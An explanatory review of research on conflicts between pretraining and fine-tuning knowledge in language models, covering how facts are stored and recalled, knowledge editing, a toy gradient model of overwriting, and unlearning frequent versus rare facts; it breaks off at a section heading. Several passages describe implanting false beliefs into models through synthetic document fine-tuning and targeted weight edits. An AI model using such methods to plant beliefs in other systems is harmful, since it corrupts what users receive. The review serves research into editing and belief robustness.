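# Why language models resist overwriting well-established facts: conflicts between pretraining and fine-tuning data

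## What it means for new training data to conflict with what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns most of its facts during a long first round of training on web pages, books and other documents. Developers usually train it again on far less text, some of which may contradict the earlier text. Training adjusts a single set of numbers, called weights, to fit both.

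Suppose a model always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and a developer trains it on text that says the capital is Lyon. The developer trains a second copy of the model on text that says Maren Oldqvist, an invented person, was born in Turku. The two claims are about equally short and simple. But the model could only guess where Oldqvist was born, whereas the claim about Lyon has to displace an answer that the model gives with near certainty and that much other text takes for granted.

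### How training changes an answer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.0001 after "The capital of France is". The loss on that token is about 9.2, and it falls to about 0.7 once training has raised the probability to 0.5. The new answer's probability before any training on it, here 0.0001, is its prior probability. The loss contains no term for "Paris", which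 loses probability after this phrase only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one.

Pretraining is the long first round of training, on a very large and general collection of text. Fine-tuning is any shorter round after it, often on questions paired with the desired answers. Continued pretraining also uses ordinary documents, but with new material, usually mixed with general text to keep the model from drifting. The distinction between fine-tuning and continued pretraining is loose, since developers also fine-tune on documents. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) represents the updated model as θ + φ, where θ is the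 frozen weights and φ is the addition. Setting φ to zero restores the original model, including any facts the update had changed.

### Familiar, novel and conflicting updates

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) sorts incoming facts into three kinds. Familiar facts repeat an answer the model already gives, novel facts supply an answer where it has none, and conflicting or "dissonant" facts contradict an answer it already gives. The conflicting facts came from CounterFact, a collection of about 17,000 facts with false counterparts. For the novel facts, the researchers had a GPT model turn real statements into invented ones, such as changing "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" to "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan".

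The three kinds also affect a network differently. In a pretrained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, a simple classifier told them apart with 94.7% accuracy, using only summary statistics of the internal activity and of the weight changes that each sentence would cause. Odd names such as Sylvan Myrthil may have made the novel class easier to identify than it would be with the names of real but unknown people.

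Whether a fact is new to a model depends on the specific question, not just on whether the subject is familiar. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, use Barack Obama as their example. A model may have plenty of information about him but be unable to answer where he was born, in which case "Honolulu" is new to it. If it already answers "Honolulu", training it on "London" changes existing knowledge instead of adding any. The researchers avoided made-up facts because pairing a real subject with a false answer often creates a conflict when the experimenter meant to add new knowledge.

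Conflict also comes in degrees. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, sorted the false claims that they trained into models by how hard they expected each to be to implant:

- events dated after the model's training text ends, which nothing in that text contradicts (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025);
- false but conceivable recent events (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022);
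- subtle technical falsehoods (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing atmospheric methane);
- egregious ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

The claim that Lyon is the capital of France would belong at or near the bottom of that list. The first group, at the top, is less neutral than it looks, because the real events behind it tended to be surprising and the original model often favored the false version before any further training. A model can strongly prefer one answer without having stored any, so a measured prior probability is more useful than a label such as "novel".

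A similarly named conflict arises when a prompt contradicts what a model knows, but it involves no training. If a user's prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the model has to follow either the prompt or its weights, and the old answer returns once the sentence is removed. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three families of small models. Given one terse false sentence, models with only pretraining followed the prompt in 65–87% of cases, while versions tuned to follow instructions did so in only 22–37%. When the same falsehood came as a coherent passage with supporting detail, both kinds followed it at least 88% of the time. These figures describe how models respond to a false statement in the prompt, and they do not carry over to what happens when models are trained on that statement. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared prompting and training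 directly in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* Even after they had trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contained, those facts held up less well when challenged than facts trained into the weights.

### Testing whether a model knows a fact

Drawing these distinctions requires knowing what the model knew beforehand, and the most direct way to find out is to ask it repeatedly. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) put each question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took the model's single most likely answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per fact. They called a fact HighlyKnown if the most likely answer was right every time, MaybeKnown if it was right some of the time, WeaklyKnown if only random samples were ever right, and Unknown if no answer was right. For example, when asked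 for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, so that fact was MaybeKnown. Across the whole question set, 24% of facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown.

The grading counts an answer as right only if the string matches exactly, which causes small errors. When the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, ten were paraphrases or correct at another level of detail. More seriously, a model can contain a correct answer that never appears in its samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 samples per question from three open models. For 7.2% of questions, no sample was correct and the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.01, yet a classifier reading the model's internal state ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

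The second approach reads the probabilities the model gives to candidate answers, without sampling. The 2025 study pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and defines knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The result depends on which score is used. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and the full correct name, "Volvo Buses", almost zero (B58 is also the name of a BMW engine). The correct answers scored higher in 3 of 8 pairs. When the researchers instead showed the model each candidate and read the probability that it would call the candidate true, the correct answers scored higher in 5 of 8, though "Volvo Buses" only tied with "BMW Group". Raw answer probability also penalises long names and is split between different forms of the same answer, such as "NYC"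 and "New York City".

A model may pass either test on one phrasing and fail on another, so a careful study also uses held-out wordings, which do not occur in the training data. The definition in the 2025 study averages over all paraphrases of a question, but its experiment used a single wording because the sampling already took a lot of computation. The ten prompts in the 2024 study differ in their worked examples but not in the question itself. Even HighlyKnown therefore falls somewhat short of an established fact, meaning one that the model answers correctly and confidently across many wordings before the update. Paraphrases all ask for the same link between subject and answer, so a model could pass every one and still make no use of the fact elsewhere. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F),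 then had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

The classifier in the 7.2% result is a linear probe, a linear model trained to separate correct answers from incorrect ones using the network's internal activations. On average, the probes in the 2025 study detected 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

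Researchers disagree about how far to trust such gaps. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a case where most of the knowledge a probe detected was also present in the model's output scores. A very small model answered yes to all 1,200 logic questions, although the correct answer to half of them was no. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones almost perfectly (0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them at 0.89. The cut-off between the two answers was badly placed, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

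That explanation does not account for the 40% gap, because the 2025 study compares rankings within a question, and shifting a threshold does not change a ranking. Another result from the work behind that explanation is harder to dismiss. When models write free answers, ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat the probes, so a probe may partly be learning what right answers look like. This result comes from logic and maze problems and would need to be tested on recalled facts before assuming it holds for them. All probes are also limited to showing that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it to produce an answer.

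### Four meanings of "resistance"

Researchers who report that established facts resist change may have any of four observations in mind.

The new answer may take longer to learn. Under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, Clemente and colleagues found that conflicting facts needed twice as many passes through the data as novel ones. The 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S fitted Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Because the models and set-ups differ, the two results can't be combined to rank familiar, novel and conflicting facts by speed. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested models on their own fine-tuning data after the loss had stopped falling and found that, on average, 15.3% of the items remained unlearned. Conflict with pretraining is one of five causes they identify, so this figure doesn't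 measure the effect of conflict alone.

A second observation is that the model learns the new answer only for the wording it saw. It completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" but still says Paris when asked which city the French president governs from. Training loss cannot reveal this because it is measured only on the training sentences. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar result with knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact by making targeted changes to the weights. The edit often implanted one aspect of a claim but left the model's related knowledge unchanged.

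A model may also abandon the new answer when challenged. The same researchers implanted false claims by synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training on many machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. They then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the new claim over four turns. A model trained this way on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

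Last, the old fact may stay represented underneath. Nguyen and colleagues track the margin between the new answer y⁺ and the old answer y⁻ to a question x:

m = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

Before the update the margin m is negative, and a successful update makes it positive. But the old answer can still have a high probability when the margin is positive. If the new answer, Lyon, ends at 0.6 and the old one, Paris, at 0.3, Lyon is the model's most likely answer, but a fairly small later change in the weights could reverse the order. In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model raised the probability of the new answers as intended, while the old ones kept a high probability. Researchers can also look for a surviving belief with probes, which measure how strongly the model still represents the old fact as true after training on the new one.

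These four can vary independently, so a model might learn a claim within minutes and still drop it at the first objection. A fact is fully overwritten only if the model gives the new answer across different wordings, uses it in reasoning and keeps it when challenged. Fast learning is not evidence of any of these. Since one study counts passes through the data, another counts the arguments a model loses and a third compares log-probabilities, their results cannot be pooled into a single estimate of how resistant facts are.

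### Stubborn and fragile at once

Nguyen and colleagues describe a failure in which an updated model keeps producing the outdated answer, and they attribute it to strong priors in the pretrained weights. This seems at odds with one of the oldest findings about neural networks, that training them on new material tends to destroy what they learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Given that finding, one would expect a few training passes over "Lyon" as the capital of France to easily replace "Paris".

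A single training run can fail to overwrite the facts it targets while erasing unrelated ones. When Clemente and colleagues trained models with LoRA under fixed settings, the models learned the conflicting facts poorly but still lost unrelated facts.

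## How a fact is stored and what must change to replace it

Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" means changing whatever connects France to Paris inside the network. Researchers have mostly studied such connections by observing how models recall facts they have already learned. They have only recently trained contradictory facts into one model and looked for the point where the two answers compete.

### From a name to an answer

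Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds something to it. For one token at layer ℓ:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The term a comes from attention, whose units, called heads, copy information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities.

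*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed an influential way to read the feed-forward part. Leaving out some constants, its output for an input x is

m(x) = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where φ is a simple nonlinear function, each kᵢ is a "key" and each vᵢ is a "value". The better a key matches the input, the more of its value goes into the output. On this reading, a key responds to a pattern in the text and its value represents the tokens likely to follow. Researchers still use the formula, although *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the memory reading as one interpretation among others.

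In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how a stored fact gets from such memories to the output. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name, here "Music". In the early and middle layers, the feed-forward networks add information about the subject to that token's vector. When the researchers converted the vector for "Iron Man" back into words, the results included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut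 it by less than 30%. A token's vector cannot depend on words that come after it, so the model gathers this information before it has processed "is owned by".

Attention then brings the relation to the last token of the prompt, and a few layers later it brings information about the subject. To find the layers where this happens, the researchers blocked the last token from attending to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45% at the layers where the effect was largest, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%.

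In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers pick out the requested attribute. In GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer had the right answer as its top token for 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for the feed-forward layers. Attention had to select the answer, which ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector pointed to. Some heads also store facts. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already linked the subject to the answer. The link between France and Paris may therefore be stored partly in feed-forward weights and partly in attention weights.

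Replacing a fact probably doesn't require rebuilding the attention patterns used to recall it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on invented biographies and found that these patterns formed before the model learned facts about individuals. When they later fine-tuned the model on new people, the patterns stayed stable, and most of the effects of fine-tuning came from changes in the feed-forward memories. These updates added new facts rather than contradicting old ones, so it is an inference that a conflicting update would also keep the attention patterns and change the information they carry.

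### Several contributions to one score

The three steps might suggest a chain that a change at any one point would break. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the last part of recall works more like a sum. They studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because layers only add to the vector, the researchers could split the score of "Italy" into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward networks:

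- subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome";
- relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the names of many countries, whatever the subject;
- mixed heads attend to both and combine the two effects;
- feed-forward networks at the last token also raise countries in general.

Most of these components could not answer the question alone. The model answers "Italy" because the components raise its score both as something associated with the Colosseum and as a country. Subject heads contribute even when their information is irrelevant. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

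The researchers compare this to a program that checks whether a number is divisible by six. It gives one point for divisibility by two and one for divisibility by three, subtracts 1.5, and answers yes if the result is positive. The program is always right, although neither test is enough by itself.

Additive recall has a direct consequence for overwriting. For answers of one token, the margin between the new and old answers is the difference between their scores, and that difference is itself (approximately) a sum over components c:

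log P(new) − log P(old) ≈ Σ_c [score_c(new) − score_c(old)]

Training can make this sum positive by adding support for Lyon in a few places without changing the components that favor Paris, so the old fact can remain in the model.

The mechanism also runs in one direction, from the subject's tokens to the answer. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this helps explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model that has learned to name Lyon as the capital of France might therefore still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France".

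Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted a fact as known if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. But the general account has lasted. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes factual recall as several mechanisms that add together, and *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two active sites in every language model it tested, one in the early layers at the subject's tokens and the other in the middle-to-late layers at the last token.

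### Locating a fact and changing it

If a network stored a fact in one place, the obvious way to replace it would be to change the weights there. Researchers have often looked for such a place with causal tracing. In one example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the probability recovered. The knowledge-editing method ROME makes a small, targeted change to one feed-forward layer, which its developers chose using the average result of such traces.

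Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

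ROME scored close to the maximum at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. One version of the editing task was designed to match tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted success to some degree on that version, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

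Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, similarly found that MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, worked about equally well whichever layers they edited. They concluded that knowledge must be spread through the whole network. That doesn't follow, because an edit can succeed in places where the original fact was never stored, as the GPT-J results show.

The choice of token mattered much more. When Deng and colleagues applied ROME at the last token of the question instead of the subject's last token, accuracy fell from 78% to 44% on the original questions and from 68% to 24% on paraphrases. This fits the account of enrichment. Different questions about France share the tokens of its name, so changing what the model retrieves at those tokens can affect many wordings. The end of a question varies with the phrasing.

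More recent work suggests why researchers have had limited success finding a single location for each fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers a model needs to recall a fact. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and sent the vector for her name through only some of the layers. In the skipped layers, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it did not need the skipped layers for that fact.

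Recalling most facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B required several layers, often with unneeded layers in between. Most facts also had at least one backup set of layers that produced the same answer. These backups were longer and reached deeper into the network than the set the model normally uses. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it interferes with a step the subject's vector has to go through, regardless of where the fact is stored. Backups might also preserve an old answer after an update that changes only the usual set, but this is speculative because the experiment redirected activations without retraining the models.

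Where a fact is stored also seems to depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models. Early feed-forward layers were important in the GPT and LLaMA families, as earlier work had found, but early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. The evidence is mixed. Restoring early attention in the Qwen-based models had a large effect, but corrupting it had little, and the researchers had to set whole outputs to zero before attention's role became clear. Still, an editing method designed around GPT's feed-forward layers may not suit a Qwen model.

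### Two answers in the same weights

All these experiments examined facts on which the model had a single answer. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, gave models two conflicting answers to some questions. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people, and for 1,000 of them added a second biography that contradicted the first about the person's university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for instance, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The made-up names start with different tokens, so the first token of an answer shows which biography the model is following.

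The researchers continued pretraining GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on this text. They also trained a copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

They used the logit lens to see where the conflict arises. This technique converts each layer's vector directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, which gives a provisional answer at every layer. In GPT-2 XL, entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell at the same pace in the conflicted and clean copies until layer 40 of 48. From there it continued toward 0 in the clean copy but rose toward 1 in the conflicted copy. (If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers.) The other three models showed a similar pattern.

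The conflict becomes visible in the final layers. Pham and colleagues conclude that it also arises there, but it may begin earlier. Models extract answers in the upper layers even when there is no conflict, so rival records stored much earlier might not affect the provisional answers until those layers. The researchers also acknowledge that the logit lens is less reliable in early layers.

Intervening in the late layers does change the answer. They took the prompts on which the conflicted copy followed the contradictory biography, about half of the total, and tried to make it give the other answer:

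| Intervention | Invented people | Real-world facts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the output of the most effective attention layer with the clean copy's | 21–67% | 14–43% |
| Switch off the 30 heads that most support the current answer | 42–65% | 33–52% |
| Amplify fivefold the 30 heads that most support the other answer | 84–99% | 48–78% |

The ranges give the share of answers that flipped across the four models. Switching heads off worked less well partly because some heads supported both answers. Switching off only the heads that favored one answer succeeded in 67–99% of cases with invented people.

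Pham and colleagues also looked for a general mechanism that settles conflicts by searching for heads that were important in at least half of the cases. Intervening on these heads flipped at most 52% of answers about invented people and 29% about real-world facts. The search was coarse, but they think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve each answer and the stronger signal determines the output. We would expect the same if recall is additive.

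The real-world facts came from DynamicQA, which includes facts that change over time and disputed facts. The researchers trained the models on both the original statements and altered versions. The weaker effects could mean that facts from pretraining are harder to replace, but the tests also differed in other ways. For invented people, the researchers checked only the first token of the answer, while for real-world facts they compared the whole answer. They also could not control how often either answer had appeared in the pretraining text, and they suggest this is why fewer heads favored only one of the answers.

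The experiment with invented people has another limitation as evidence about overwriting. Both biographies came from the same round of training, so neither answer was established before the model started learning the other. The interventions also changed activations during a single run without changing the weights. They show that a stronger signal can change which answer the model gives, but not how much training it takes to produce that signal.

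### A toy model of the update

A simple calculation can suggest an answer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and real models are far more complicated.

Suppose only two answers are possible, and the old one has a probability of 0.9999 and the new one 0.0001. The log-odds of the new answer are s = log[p / (1 − p)], where p is its probability. They start at −9.21 and must rise to 0 for the new answer to reach a probability of 0.5. For an unknown entity with 100 equally likely answers, p starts at 0.01 and s at −4.60, so the log-odds need to rise only half as much.

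That doesn't mean it needs twice the training. The loss is −log p. Assume that training can move each answer's score freely and that it uses plain gradient descent with very small steps. Let t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The score of the new answer then rises at a rate of 1 − p, and every other answer's score falls at a rate equal to its own probability. For the established fact, the old answer holds all the remaining probability, so its score falls as fast as the new one rises:

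ds/dt = 2(1 − p)

Since 1 − p = 1/(1 + eˢ), the training needed to reach one half is

t = ½ ∫ (1 + eˢ) ds, from −9.21 to 0, ≈ 5.1

For the unknown entity, 99 rivals share the downward push. Each falls at only (1 − p)/99, which gives ds/dt = (100/99)(1 − p) and

t = 0.99 ∫ (1 + eˢ) ds, from −4.60 to 0, ≈ 5.5

Replacing the established fact takes slightly less training. The new answer's log-odds have further to rise, but the loss also pushes hard against the dominant old answer. A low prior probability therefore does not by itself produce resistance on the trained wording. However, Clemente and colleagues found that conflicting facts took twice as many passes to learn, so real models must contain obstacles that this version leaves out.

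Training on one wording of a fact can also change the scores for wordings outside the training data. Suppose the model computes its scores with a linear memory, by multiplying a matrix W by a key vector k of length one that represents the wording. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes such a memory, which stores log-probabilities and keeps its entries separate by giving them nearly perpendicular keys. Gradient descent adds a multiple of the training key to each row of W. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that the result of training any linear layer this way can be written in terms of its training examples. When training on k changes its scores by some amount, the scores for another wording with key k′ change by that amount times the overlap k · k′.

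Take an untrained wording that overlaps the trained one by 0.5 and starts from the same probabilities. Its log-odds rise half as fast. For the established fact to reach one half there, the log-odds on the trained wording must rise by 18.4 instead of 9.2, ending at +9.21:

t = ½ ∫ (1 + eˢ) ds, from −9.21 to +9.21, ≈ 5,000

For the unknown entity, they must end at +4.60:

t = 0.99 ∫ (1 + eˢ) ds, from −4.60 to +4.60, ≈ 107

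Almost all of the extra training needed to replace an established fact comes after the model has learned the new answer in the trained wording. Once the probability p of that answer is close to 1, the rate 1 − p is close to zero, so each further training step barely changes the answer to the untrained wording. For that answer to change too, p must reach 0.9999 for the established fact, but only 0.99 for the unknown entity.

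The result is very sensitive to the overlap. At an overlap of 0.8, the established fact needs about 11 units and the unknown entity about 9. At one third, the established fact needs roughly 50 million and the unknown entity 9,700. In practice, an update might soon change the model's answers to close paraphrases of the trained sentence but not to more distant questions.

More varied training text is one way around this. Suppose the developer divides the training equally among n wordings, each of which overlaps every other, and the untrained one, by 0.5. The untrained wording now gains from all of them, and the log-odds on the trained wordings only need to end at 9.21/n for the established fact and 4.60/n for the unknown entity. Each of them gets a smaller share of the training but also gains from the others, which multiplies the total by 2n/(n + 1). The amounts needed for the untrained wording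 to reach one half are then:

| Trained wordings | Established fact | Unknown entity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,009 | 107 |
| 2 | 76 | 22 |
| 4 | 17 | 14 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 11.9 |

The toy model therefore predicts that varied wordings matter most for conflicting updates. Adding a second wording cuts the training needed by over 98% for the established fact and by 79% for the unknown entity. With ten wordings, the gap between the two disappears. The many differently written documents in synthetic document fine-tuning would help for the same reason.

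Two of the assumptions make the contrast look sharper than it probably is in practice. Real models rarely spread their guesses evenly over the possible answers for a person absent from their training data. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models confidently gave wrong attributes for unseen people, though with less confidence than for people in the training data. Many "unknown" entities would therefore fall between the two columns.

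The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters more. Pham and colleagues and Zucchet and colleagues both used AdamW, which rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients and so partly counteracts the flattening of the loss. If AdamW kept the log-odds on the trained wording rising at a constant rate, the established fact would need only about twice as much training as the unknown entity, not 47 times as much. Extra wordings would then save the same proportion of training in both cases, and the prediction would fail. When a model trains on many facts at once, the rescaling depends on all of their gradients together, so the true effect probably lies between these extremes. Researchers could test the prediction by training conflicting and novel facts on equal amounts of text, varying only the number of wordings, and comparing the answers to newly worded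 questions.

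## Why facts repeated often in the training text are harder to remove or replace

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts that appear more often in the training text are harder to remove. They counted how often related names occur near each other in Dolma, a public collection of roughly three trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo. "France" and "Paris" occur within 200 tokens of each other about 18.4 million times, compared with about 44,000 times for Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad. If the hypothesis also holds for replacing facts, it should be harder to teach a model that Lyon is the capital of France than to teach it a false capital for Aruba.

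### Copies and restatements

A fact may recur because one web page is copied to a hundred sites or because a hundred writers state it in their own words. Both cases can produce the same co-occurrence count, but they probably affect a model differently. As in the toy model, another copy of a sentence that the model already predicts well barely changes the weights, while a new wording also strengthens the answer in other contexts.

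Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) compared exact repetition with paraphrasing in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by inserting passages about invented facts into the pretraining data of OLMo models. Each exposure raised the probability the model assigned to the inserted fact, but part of the gain faded as training continued on other text. This loss followed a power law, fast at first and then slower. Models forgot the facts faster when the passages were exact copies than when they were paraphrases.

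Frequent facts therefore benefit from how closely their repetitions are spaced, as well as how many there are, because they recur before the last gain has faded. In Dolma, France and Paris appear together once in every 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. Large pretraining runs process millions of tokens per step, so the pair appears in nearly every step. A pair with a count of about 200 appears about once in ten billion tokens.

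Copies also seem to be a poor way to teach a model a conflicting answer, though the evidence is weak. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write press releases around false facts, such as Manila being the twin city of Lyon, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on them for 30 passes. Afterwards the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the original one in 50% of cases. They did not compare this with training on many differently worded documents. The model also preferred the right answer only half the time on neighbouring facts that should not have changed, so the training may simply have damaged it.

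### Removing frequent and rare biographies

The best-controlled evidence on frequency comes from studies of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge without replacing it. Krishnan and colleagues wrote biographies of 10,000 invented people, giving each a randomly chosen birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They used ChatGPT to write 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so one biography might say a person "worked at" a company and another that she "built a career" there.

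The researchers divided the people into four groups. Half formed a retain group, and the unlearning was supposed to preserve the facts about them. A sixth formed the frequent group, a sixth the rare group, and the rest were used to measure side effects. The frequent group's biographies appeared ten times as often. The researchers made the extra biographies by restating the same facts with newly drawn templates rather than copying the existing text.

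They then trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, on all the biographies and on questions about the retain group only. This tests whether a model can answer questions about people it has only read about. The models learned to do this sooner for the frequent group, but by the end of training they answered about 80% of questions correctly for each of the other groups. Training made 100 passes over the data, so the models saw even the "rare" facts many times.

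Unlearning used only questions and answers, one attribute at a time, and minimised a sum of two losses:

L = L_forget + α L_retain

The second term is the ordinary loss on the retain group, and α sets its weight. Krishnan and colleagues tried three versions of the first:

- gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary loss and so pushes the correct answer's probability down;
- SimNPO, which also pushes it down but uses a loss borrowed from preference training;
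- refusal training, which uses the ordinary loss to teach the answer "I don't know".

Gradient ascent on the employer attribute in the 20-million-parameter model reduced question accuracy to below 20% for both groups, so by that measure the model had forgotten frequent and rare employers about equally well. When the researchers then prompted it with the start of a biography, stopping just before the employer's name, the frequent group kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy than the rare group. The model still had much of the knowledge and could produce it when the prompt looked like the original text.

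Models also retained more facts from the frequent group at the other model sizes and with SimNPO. Larger models suppressed answers to the questions but completed more of the biographies correctly, so a larger model could appear to have forgotten as much as a smaller one while retaining more of the facts.

Refusal training was the exception, as biography completion never dropped below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorised a reply to these questions, "I don't know", that was absent from their earlier training.

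The random attributes rule out several explanations for the gap. Frequently mentioned people did not have better-known employers or more links to other facts. But their biographies were worded in more ways as well as repeated more often, so the varied wording could also explain the gap. A third group with ten identical copies of each biography would have separated the effect of wording from that of repetition. Based on the results of Chang and colleagues, that group would probably have fallen between the other two.

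### Counting facts in a real training set

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model tuned to follow instructions. They used three sets of facts and sorted the facts in each set into low, medium and high groups by co-occurrence count. The third set, from a question collection called zsRE, mixes many kinds of fact.

| Facts | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
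|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| zsRE (mixed) | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

They removed either the low or the high group and aimed to retain the medium group. They tested the result with reworded questions. They also showed the model each question with its answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false".

For the same damage to the model's other abilities, answer scores fell less in the high group than in the low group. When the high group's answer scores did fall as far, its true-or-false scores stayed at 99% or above. The low group also lost more on the true-or-false test. The runs were hard to tune, and the researchers found that models collapsed more often than they forgot effectively.

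Co-occurrence counts are a rough measure of how often a fact appears in the training text. The low group of books includes *Othello*, with a count of 128, because the researchers searched for its full title, "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice". The fact that Shakespeare wrote *Othello* surely appears far more often than that. Counts can also be too high. Jesus and Mary occur together nine million times, but many of those passages don't mention that she was his mother. The groups' counts are so far apart that such errors probably weaken the measured effect more than they create it.

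The absolute counts are not evidence of a threshold above which facts become hard to remove. The pair Aruba and Oranjestad is in the low group for capitals, but its count is about twice the median for the high group of books.

### Popular facts and edits that revert

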